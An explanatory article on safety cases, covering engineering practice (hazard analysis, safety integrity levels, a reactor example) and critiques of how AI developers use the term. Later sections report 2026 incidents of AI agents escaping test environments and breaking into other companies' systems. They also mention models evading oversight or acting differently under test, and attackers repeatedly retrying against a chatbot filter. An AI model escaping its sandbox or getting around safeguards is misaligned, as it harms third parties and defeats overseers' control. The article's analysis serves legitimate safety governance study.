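# Safety engineers' objections to the way AI labs use safety cases

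## What a safety case is, and how AI developers came to write them

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, a customer or a senior manager relies on it to decide whether the system may operate. The method entered the British nuclear industry in the 1960s and later spread to offshore oil, defence, aviation and self-driving cars. From about 2024, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and researchers who study how to govern those models adopted the term. Some safety engineers object that the AI versions leave out much of the work that a safety case exists to record. That work is easiest to see in British defence procurement, where the customer has written down what it expects.

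### The parts of a safety case

*Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a UK Ministry of Defence standard, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". An earlier issue used "operating environment". That wording remains in ASEMS's *Safety Case* (an entry in the ministry's online safety guidance) and in many papers on AI. The standard applies to contractors, and "system" can mean anything from an engine to an air traffic control centre.

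A contractor first has to describe the system's application, boundaries and environment, along with any other system, existing or planned, that is known to connect or interact with it. Later steps depend on this description, because a function that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the two main international standards bodies' guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. For instance, a tank of chlorine is a hazard, and a rupture of the tank is a hazardous event. The guide also tells readers to consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses that the supplier did not intend but that follow from readily predictable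 human behaviour.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires a contractor to identify all hazards and the accidents they could lead to, from all credible causes within the agreed scope, using a systematic process that the contractor can justify. These causes include human error, cyber attack, random and systematic failures, and the unwanted effects of functions that are working normally. For new technology, the contractor must also consider kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. Engineers have several established techniques for identifying hazards. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, they go through a design part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they look for unsafe control actions, such as a command that arrives too late. The contractor records the findings in a hazard log and keeps it up to date for the length of the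 contract.

ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm once the event has begun. Defence contractors estimate the severity and likelihood of each accident they have identified, using numbers where they can. Otherwise, the ministry may agree to a justified qualitative estimate of a reasonable worst case.

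Since no product is free of risk, ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they tie tolerability to what a society currently accepts in the context at hand. British practice adds the ALARP principle: risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". To apply it, the person responsible weighs a risk against the trouble, time and money that it would take to control it. The UK Ministry of Defence, following the national health and safety regulator, distinguishes three zones:

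- If a risk is broadly acceptable, and no group or individual bears an unusually high share of it, following current codes and good practice is enough.
- If a risk is tolerable only when ALARP, the organisation must go beyond good practice and keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.
- If a risk is intolerable, the organisation must reduce it whatever the cost.

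Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards and the risk estimates. These requirements state what the equipment and the people around it must do to control each hazard. Every requirement should trace back to a hazard or to another stated source, such as a law. The ministry also ranks the means of control, from most to least preferred: eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls, administrative controls such as procedures, and protective clothing and monitoring.

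A requirement for a protective function has two parts, according to IEC's (2022) overview of IEC 61508, its general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The first is what the function must do, which comes from the hazard analysis. For example, a certain valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The second is safety integrity, or how dependably the function must do it, which comes from the risk assessment. IEC reports a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which the most common primary cause was faulty specification, at 44% of cases, followed by changes made after commissioning, at 20%.

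Engineers grade safety integrity in four bands, the safety integrity levels or SILs. For a function that the plant needs only rarely, no more than about once a year, each band limits the probability that the function fails when needed. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, give the bands in a paper on military AI, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025):

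| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure, so a function that fails on one demand in a hundred cuts the number of accidents by a factor of 100. A SIL applies to a single safety function, so a whole plant can't be "SIL 3". SILs cover systematic failures, such as those caused by software errors or missing requirements, as well as worn-out parts. According to the IEC, the levels were created because complex systems increasingly fail for systematic reasons.

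### Argument, evidence and acceptance

Once the requirements are set, the contractor has to show that the system meets them. The evidence may consist of test results, operating history, calculations and expert judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for objective evidence where practicable, and for evidence of different kinds, so that a mistake in one item does not invalidate the whole case. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim of safety. Without it, a reader could not tell whether the evidence is sufficient.

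Two notations help engineers lay out the argument so that others can check it. A Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram starts from a top-level goal, such as "the system is acceptably safe in this setting". Strategies break the goal into smaller goals, until each ends in a "solution", a reference to a piece of evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the University of York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), serves much the same purpose with different symbols. Adelard, a British safety consultancy which uses CAE for its safety cases, starts with claims about a property of the system or a subsystem and links them to the evidence through explicit arguments.

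A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. When a safety case includes defeaters, its authors must answer them or weaken the claim. Khlaaf and Myers West present defeaters as the field's long-standing answer to confirmation bias, the worry that authors will gather only what supports their conclusion. The ministry's standard has a similar concept, "counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a specific safety claim. Contractors must use engineering methods capable of finding it.

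The contractor has to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the controls are in place. Where the evidence falls short, the contractor must also justify operating the system anyway and say how to reduce the remaining risk. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's standard, only an accountable person, and not the contractor, can judge that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An accountable person is someone with the authority to take safety decisions about the activity. In military aviation this may be a Duty Holder, who is legally accountable for the safe operation of the systems in his or her charge. The ministry may also appoint an Independent Safety Auditor from an outside organisation, without the contractor having a say, to check whether the safety work is correct and fit for purpose.

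Teams develop a safety case over years. Under ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for its project teams, they start it at the concept stage, when the requirements are still open, and it is supposed to influence the design. They issue a safety case report, a summary of the argument and evidence so far, before milestones such as user trials, production and entry into service. Once the system is in use, they review the case against what happens, including accidents, near misses and use outside the declared limits. Its length depends on the system's complexity and risk, and the case for a simple item may be a few pages long.

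### An illustration: a reactor protection system

This example uses invented figures but the usual method. A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down if the core becomes too hot. The operator expects to need it about once in ten years, so the demand rate, *d*, is 0.1 a year. Suppose the tolerable rate, *h*, for an accident in which the system fails to shut the reactor down is 5 in 100,000 a year, or 0.00005.

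An accident requires two things to coincide: the core overheats, and the protection system fails at that moment. The accident rate is therefore the demand rate multiplied by the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). The largest acceptable PFD follows by division, in the form that the equipment maker Omron gives in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

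PFD = *h* / *d* = 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005

The system may fail on one demand in 2,000. That lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the shutdown function has to meet SIL 3.

This number becomes a safety requirement, and the engineers build the safety case around it. The top claim is that the protection system is acceptably safe for this reactor, on this site, under these operating rules. Beneath it they need at least the following claims, each with its own evidence:

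- The hazard analysis has found the ways in which the core can overheat, and the system detects every one of them in time.
- The reactor will need the system no more than once in ten years. Operating records from this plant and similar ones would support the claim.
- An accident rate of 5 in 100,000 a year is tolerable, and any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
- The system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000.
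- Staff will test and maintain the equipment as often as the reliability calculation assumes.

The fourth claim takes the most work because, at one demand in ten years, the plant will never have enough operating history to settle it. Engineers can combine failure data for the sensors, the logic and the shutdown mechanism to estimate the chance of failure from random hardware faults. For faults in the design or the software, they need reviews and analysis, and they can also run simulated demands. If the simulations are realistic and independent of one another, about 6,000 in a row without a failure would support the figure of one in 2,000 with 95% confidence.

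Now a reviewer notices that all the temperature sensors draw on the same power supply. This is a defeater, because the calculation treated the sensors as if they failed independently, and one electrical fault could disable them all. The engineers must either install separate supplies or lower the reliability they claim and look for the missing protection elsewhere.

The example also shows why the definition specifies "a given environment". If the operator later runs the reactor in a way that triggers the protection system once a year, the same arithmetic gives a limit of one failure in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. The old safety case then no longer holds, although the protection system is unchanged. Even when every claim is sound, a named person has to accept the residual accident rate of up to 5 in 100,000 a year.

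### From nuclear plants to AI models

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 then required British offshore oil and gas operators to produce them. Before that, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a safety goal and the operator must argue that it has met it. The approach later spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and autonomous vehicles. There were some serious failures during this period,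 the best known being the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006.

The term reached AI companies within roughly a year. In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases*, which proposed how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI systems. *Safety Cases* describes the safety case as a method used in six British industries. In a passage that Feakins and colleagues quote, it defines a safety case as "a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm" once its developer deploys it in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues were considering catastrophic harm, on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They applied the argument to a "deployment window", a set period in which the model is in use, and noted that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training.

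In August 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, set up a research programme on safety cases. Its researchers then wrote sketches and templates for particular arguments. One is for "cyber inability", the argument that a model is safe with respect to cyber attacks because tests show it cannot carry them out. Another is a sketch for AI control, where the argument relies on safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to undermine them.

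Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, followed in October 2024. They cite the Ministry of Defence and define a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by evidence" for the claim that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". They divide it into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. A frontier AI safety case is one written for a highly capable general-purpose model, and their paper includes a sketch of how one might look:

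- The scope is an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account, while a second AI system flags suspected misuse to staff.
- The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million a year.
- The argument is an inability argument, which breaks down into a set of dangerous capabilities that the model must not have.
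- The evidence includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, consultations with experts on where to draw the capability limits, test results, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a safety case of this kind would be sufficient. They expect the developer to write the case before a major decision, an independent third party to review it, and the board or a regulator to use it.

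By then four developers had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Sixteen companies had promised to do so before the AI Action Summit in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for managing the risks of all its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. In a framework, the company typically names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and states what precautions it will take once a model crosses a threshold. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could base a safety case on its framework by arguing that the model stays below every threshold. They would count this argument as a safety case only if it also justified the thresholds themselves.

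Some frameworks came to mention safety cases directly, in wording that Khlaaf and Myers West quote. Google DeepMind's framework lists "safety cases with red-team validation" among its safeguards and describes this as "a robustness target set based on a safety case". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Anthropic's policy uses the term "affirmative case" for a positive argument that the company's models will not try on their own to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe.

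The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks whose first full edition came out in January 2025, takes its definition of a safety case from papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. According to Feakins and colleagues, so does the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from later that year. The York researchers call this body of work "alignment safety cases", after AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the page *AI safety cases* gives a definition close to the defence one. It says the argument must show that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment, and that it typically covers the operational context, the hazards and their consequences, the controls, and any remaining risk.

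## The charge that AI labs have redefined the term

Heidy Khlaaf has worked as a safety engineer and inside an AI company. According to her AI Now Institute profile, she led safety audits of software for drones and large nuclear plants that contributed to safety cases. She also led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. In *Safety Co-Option*, she and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". They mean that these groups keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but replace its methods, which lets AI into military use at a lower standard than other equipment must meet.

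The critics argue, roughly, that AI developers gave "safety" a new meaning and then took over the public's decision about how much risk to accept. On this view, a "safety case" in the developers' frameworks no longer shows that a system meets a limit society has set, but officials who know the older meaning may still rely on it when they approve a system.

### Safety, intent and capability

Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety" as systems engineers do, to mean preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. They argue that people in AI have come to confuse safety with alignment (whether a model pursues what people intend) or capability (whether a model could do something dangerous). Neither covers the harm a system can do while working exactly as its designers intended.

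One of their examples is an Israeli military algorithm that used data from nearby mobile phone masts to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. Tests for hostile aims or dangerous capabilities would have found nothing wrong with it, but an engineer doing a hazard analysis would have asked what would happen if the estimate was too low.

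As another example, the same paper reports that Israeli forces have used general-purpose AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. Poor performance is dangerous in a translation tool that helps to choose targets, yet in an inability argument a poor test result counts in favour of safety.

These examples show that capability tests miss a large class of harms, but not that dangerous capabilities fall outside safety. A model that could guide a novice through an attack on a water supply seems to fit ISO/IEC's definition of a hazard. Khlaaf and Myers West partly agree, noting that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and that applying systematic safety thinking to capability tests can be constructive. On this point they cite, among other works, a hazard analysis framework for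 code-writing models that Khlaaf and four co-authors published in 2022. But they reject the use of capability tests in place of a safety assessment.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

For the argument about thresholds, they draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis and worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr's 1969 paper is on the reading list for *Computer Says Kill*, a Computer Says Maybe podcast episode with Khlaaf. Its subtitle is a question about what society is "willing to pay for safety".

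Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person will bear. A risk threshold is the level above which someone must act to reduce the risk. Starr thought analysts could estimate how likely and how severe an accident would be, but that how much risk to accept also depended on public attitudes and values. He believed that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with the estimate, and he saw experts also making the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

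Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. Individual risk, in the modern definition, is the probability that a given person dies in a given year, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people. On Starr's individual scale, one person disabled for a year is a greater loss than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the total days lost are the same. According to Starr, democratic governments use both scales, while autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal one to preserve the regime. Khlaaf and Myers West see the same imbalance in the argument that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China, because it uses an advantage to the nation to justify likely harm to soldiers and civilians.

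For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of one death a year per 10,000 people, which he compared to the risks of routine living that people normally accept. His design target was one per 100 million, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. (The passage as quoted in *Safety Co-Option* converts the target to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01.) Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to set comparable limits for AI, through bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary.

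The history does not fully support this argument. Starr, who had made his career in the nuclear industry, recommended the figures himself, so technologists did propose thresholds for nuclear power. Starr distinguished proposing a threshold from deciding on one. By that standard, an AI company may suggest a tolerable accident rate, but it oversteps when it also accepts the risk on everyone else's behalf, which it does by default wherever no public body has set a limit.

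Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that setting a threshold can take years or decades. In the meantime, they would hold military AI to the thresholds that already apply to military systems, but a public chatbot has no obvious equivalent. They also reject requiring only that an AI system do as well as the average person. They argue that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, so the comparison misses the failures that matter most for safety.

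A focus on catastrophe is not in itself a departure from Starr, since democratic governments also consider societal risk. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes an illustrative limit on the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people, which is a recognisable societal risk criterion. But it does not limit the risk to any one person, and Khlaaf and Myers West would want to know who had agreed to it. They similarly object that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, lacks concrete thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to judge what risk is acceptable.

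Developers argue publicly for accepting some risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, according to the L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). He was free to say so under Starr's division of labour, but "some bad things" is not a threshold anyone could check a system against. The objection has spread beyond safety engineers. Ramos argued in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies which profit from their products should not be alone in "deciding how much risk our societies should accept".

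### The wording of the DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks

The dispute over wording concerns a few short phrases. Google DeepMind counts safety cases among its safeguards and bases a "robustness target" on them. Khlaaf and Myers West find two mistakes here. The first is to treat a safety case as a source of targets. Society sets a threshold, with the help of risk analysis, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. If developers derive the target from the safety case, the people who supply the evidence also set the threshold it has to meet.

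How serious this is depends on what DeepMind means by a robustness target. In the reactor example, the engineers worked out the shutdown system's target from a tolerable accident rate as part of the safety work, and they had to defend it in the safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West write that a safety case must show that its targets are well founded. If DeepMind starts from an accepted level of harm and works out how well its safeguards must resist attack, its method is ordinary, though its wording is loose. But DeepMind's description of the target includes no accepted level of harm. It refers to "factors like the critical capability and deployment context", neither of which sets a limit on risk. The complaint about missing thresholds therefore stands, but the complaint that DeepMind reasons in the wrong direction is harder to sustain.

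The second alleged mistake is to list a safety case as a mitigation, and this criticism seems right. A document does not make a system less dangerous, and it has no place in the UK Ministry of Defence's ranking of controls. The mistake would matter less if a developer refused to release a model until reviewers had accepted its safety case, because that refusal would be a control.

Khlaaf and Myers West object that Anthropic, in its "affirmative case", doesn't quantify its claim about what its models will not do or define "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously". Definitions are easier to supply than numbers, and Clymer and colleagues defined "catastrophe".

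A probability is harder to supply because a tendency to undermine safety measures would be a systematic fault that every copy of the model might share. Engineers would therefore learn less from counting failures than they do with worn-out parts. They would still begin with a tolerable failure rate, since it determines how much evidence they need, but Anthropic's claim doesn't include one.

Anthropic's phrase also avoids the term "safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West accept that people can use Claims, Arguments, Evidence for goals other than safety, in what engineers call an assurance case, but they object to calling such a case a safety case. The charge of borrowing a name therefore fits DeepMind's wording much better than Anthropic's.

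"Red-teaming" is a borrowed term too. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond, whereas AI developers test the model itself and then adjust its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think the closest established technique is boundary or stress testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual inputs to expose unknown failures. They say red-teaming can't replace a hazard analysis, because testers who haven't specified a setting have nothing to measure a harm against. They also cite research in which safeguards adjusted after such tests proved brittle. "Safety cases with red-team validation" could, though, describe a case that rests on other analysis and then undergoes an attack as a final check, and only the developer's practice can show whether it does.

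All these criticisms concern particular texts, which the companies can rewrite at any time. The reference list in *Safety Co-Option* dates Anthropic's policy to September 2023 and DeepMind's framework page to April 2025. DeepMind could easily meet both complaints about its use of "safety case" by describing the safety case as a demonstration and removing it from the list of mitigations, but editing the page would not produce a threshold that the public had agreed to.

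### Whether the word misleads anyone

Khlaaf and Myers West fear that duty holders in defence will take "safety case" as a sign that a system complies with military standards, and will approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". They cite Task Force Lima as evidence that defence is moving in this direction. The US Department of Defense created the task force to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models, and the task force adopted capability evaluation instead of established defence methods. The department then set up a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

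This shows a military customer choosing weaker methods, but not that the vocabulary caused the choice. The paper names no official who approved a system because its developer had called a document a safety case. Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, whom the paper quotes, was not misled. She said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The claim that the term "safety case" misleads duty holders is a reasonable prediction, but no instance has been documented so far.

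The evidence is better for a related claim, that military customers let developers judge the risks of their own products. In September 2026, The Intercept (2026) reported on Pentagon contracts for AI companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The contracts credit the companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", a claim Khlaaf disputed. In remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduced, she called self-reporting a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", and said independent assessment would serve the public better. In another article in The Intercept (2026), she objected to private companies making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including decisions about targets and the limits on a model's use.

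### From weapons to chatbots

*Safety Co-Option* is about defence, and some of its arguments apply only there. A company that releases a chatbot to the public does not claim to meet a military standard, and there is no duty holder to mislead, although a board or a regulator could be misled in the same way. The argument about thresholds applies more widely. ISO/IEC's definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk covers consumer products as well as missiles, and in either case someone has to say what is tolerable.

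Khlaaf and Myers West argue that military and civilian safety standards influence each other, so low thresholds in defence may later become normal in policing, energy and border control. A more immediate link is that military and commercial users may share the same model, and the paper describes a lack of separation between the two. A framework that a company wrote with public release in mind can then be applied in a combat setting that nobody considered when writing it.

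Khlaaf makes the civilian argument directly in *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, an interview with Weihe that deals with autonomous vehicles and nuclear power plants. The argument carries over almost unchanged to a nuclear plant, because the operator can name the application and regulators already have limits on risk. It is weakest for a general assistant, because the developer has not specified a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West consider that specification necessary before anyone can assess safety.

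### Putting a number on deliberate misuse

Khlaaf and Myers West print the table of safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of a quantified threshold. It is much harder to set a SIL, and to show that a safety function meets it, when the demands on that function come from people trying to defeat the system.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter stops a chatbot from helping with a dangerous task, and that it fails on one attempt in 1,000. For a reactor's shutdown system, that would sit on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. But a reactor does not overheat again on purpose after a successful shutdown, whereas an attacker can simply try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

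1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.001, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a filter that fails no more than about once in 100,000 attempts, which is the strictest end of the SIL 4 range.

Even this overstates the filter's reliability, because the attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal. Once one of them finds a wording that works, others can copy it, and the failure rate for that wording may approach 100%. A test using ordinary harmful requests would not reveal this, however large the sample. The demand rate is also unstable, because it depends on how many people want to do harm and whether they have heard that the filter is easy to beat.

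So applying a SIL to misuse unchanged would give false precision. The demand for numbers still stands, though, because a government could set a tolerable yearly rate for a given kind of catastrophe, whatever its cause. Developers could then state how much time, skill and money an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, and use this to support a claim about the yearly rate. That claim would rely heavily on judgement about who the attackers are, but outsiders could at least see where the judgement lay and dispute it.

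### The break-ins of 2026

Later events have cast most doubt on the argument's dismissal of claims about what models might do on their own. In *Safety Co-Option*, Khlaaf and Myers West wrote of a "speculative ascription of autonomy" to AI models and said claims such as Anthropic's lacked evidence beyond hypothetical scenarios. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

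This did not change Khlaaf's view. In an interview quoted by the AI Now Institute, she told the television programme Amanpour and Company that the real story was OpenAI "sidelining very basic engineering practices". She added that talk of autonomy or intent lets the company escape responsibility while presenting its models as extremely powerful. According to the institute's list of press appearances, she told Bloomberg that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. On the question of whether AI could kill everyone, she told CNN that scientific claims "require falsifiability". In *Nature* she called for independent oversight and meaningful penalties like those in aviation and banking.

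She may well be right about the engineering. Keeping a system under test away from other people's networks is a familiar problem, and a company that fails at it cannot blame the novelty of AI. But the break-ins also weaken the charge that claims like Anthropic's are unverifiable. The claim "This model will not get around our safety measures" now has real counterexamples, and testers can measure how often a given model tries. They can do this without a theory of machine intent, because engineers already treat the unwanted effects of a working function as a cause of accidents. Anthropic's affirmative case looks more like an ordinary safety claim than it did in 2025, though it still needs a stated limit on how often the model may fail.

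## The view that frontier AI safety cases are badly built but repairable

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York want to correct the way AI researchers write safety cases, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the field of revisionism. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, was published in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. Feakins and colleagues call the AI literature "immensely influential" and think its testing methods could become an important part of safety evaluation. They object that AI researchers borrowed the name and rationale of safety cases but too few of the methods.

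They list thirteen documents as examples of this literature and report that none has been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so fast. Two are company policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which nobody would expect a journal to review, but the other eleven are research papers or sketches.

### The argument from other industries

As Feakins and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument for AI safety cases is that industries running dangerous systems use safety cases, and techniques from those industries can carry over to frontier AI, so AI developers should use safety cases too. They add that if developers carry over none of the relevant techniques, the record of safety cases in nuclear power or aviation gives no reason to trust an AI document called a safety case, and developers should use a different term for what they are doing.

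The argument is valid, but AI developers do not meet its condition as worded. The York paper reports that every article it surveyed draws on safety engineering in some form, and that most try to use its notations. It is more plausible that the justification weakens with each important method developers leave out. How much it weakens depends on which methods made the older safety cases useful. For example, an aircraft maker's safety case would probably lose little if it dropped the diagrams but a great deal if it dropped the hazard analysis.

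Nobody has established which methods those are. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries adopt them on "face validity", meaning that the method looks sensible. If the critics are right, the record of other industries would be a fairly weak reason for AI developers to adopt safety cases, even if they copied every method faithfully.

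AI researchers also give reasons for using safety cases that do not depend on other industries. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing out an explicit argument helps developers and outsiders find shortcomings in a risk assessment, and that safety cases leave developers free to choose the methods that suit a particular system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) starts from what anyone would need to argue that a system is safe: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. But these reasons support structured arguments in general, and a developer who relies on them alone can't also claim the credibility of a method proven in other industries.

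### Safety through the life of a system

Feakins and colleagues at York object mainly that AI safety cases start too late. Safety engineers work on theirs from the concept stage until the system leaves service. For a frontier model, Feakins and colleagues would start before development, when managers could consider whether a new architecture is worth its risks, such as a model that performs better but reasons in a form people can't read. During pre-training, developers could remove material about weapons from the very large body of text that the model learns from. They could also change the later training that shapes its answers. They would then test the model before release and monitor it afterwards.

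Proponents of this view say that most of the AI literature concentrates on the moment of release. Clymer and colleagues, for example, state that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions". The argument for safety then rests on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of physical harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers also run tests, for instance to see what a bird strike does, but testing is one step among many.

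There is good reason to want more than a clean test result, because testers can only try conditions they have thought of and can stage. A design feature can also protect against conditions nobody staged. An engine casing strong enough to contain a broken blade will contain it whatever broke the blade. Developers also lose some options once a model is finished. If they discover dangerous knowledge in it, they can train it to refuse questions, but removing the knowledge is much harder than leaving it out.

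A commenter on *Safety Cases Explained*, a LessWrong post, takes the other side for AI that might be capable of seizing control. The commenter would choose a record of successful test flights over an abstract argument that the designers had thought of everything, provided that the real flight was "the same type as the test cases". For ordinary aircraft, the commenter wants both, including test flights through flocks of birds and bad weather. The condition about test cases supports much of the York authors' argument, because a general-purpose model in public use will meet requests that no tester tried, and may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

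The engine comparison has a weakness, though. An engineer can calculate how much load a part will bear from its material and thickness, so the design itself is evidence. AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its training. They test the model to find out whether filtering the training data removed dangerous knowledge, so much of the evidence from earlier stages will also come from tests. The earlier evidence is still worth having, because early tests leave time to change course, and a record of what the developer filtered out gives some reason to think that a model that scores poorly on a test of weapons knowledge lacks that knowledge and is not hiding it.

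AI companies do some safety work before a model is finished. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, surveyed their policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they call for assessments during training as well as before and after deployment. Testing during training gives the developer a chance to stop, though it is not the same as designing for safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fits the York description better. Its risk processes cover models deployed externally, and cover internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

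The events of 2026 are the best evidence for the York position. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A safety case that covered only deployment would not have addressed this. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. It made this safety decision during development, in line with York's recommendation, but only after the incident, whereas a hazard analysis would have come before it.

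Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to dividing up the life of a model. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI proposed separate components such as a "pretraining safety case", which Feakins and colleagues say breaks up a process whose stages affect one another. Yet their own proposed argument has separate branches for development, deployment and what comes after. The danger is leaving the parts unconnected. For example, a pretraining case that relies on filtered data fails if a customer later trains the model on the material that was filtered out.

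They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments from an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, and they suggest that the reverse may be true. The two views are compatible if a careful organisation is enough to make a weak model safe but is only one of the things a powerful model needs to be safe.

### Hard standards, missing arguments and risk cases

Clymer and colleagues suggest "concretising" safety case arguments into hard standards, according to Feakins and colleagues, who object that this reverses the purpose of a safety case. A safety case regime lets each operator argue in its own way, and a fixed rule takes that freedom away.

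It would certainly be too early to settle on a fixed set of safety arguments for frontier AI. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe sixteen arguments that a developer might use and rate each on whether developers could make it soon, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None gets full marks on all three.

But standards and safety cases can be used together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims and arguments into reusable types, including arguments based on adherence to recognised standards. Carmakers write safety cases and also follow ISO 26262, an international standard with its own graded integrity levels. The York authors treat this practice as a model and recommend equivalent standards for frontier AI. Their complaint is therefore fair against a rule that replaces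 the argument but has little force against a standard that the argument can cite.

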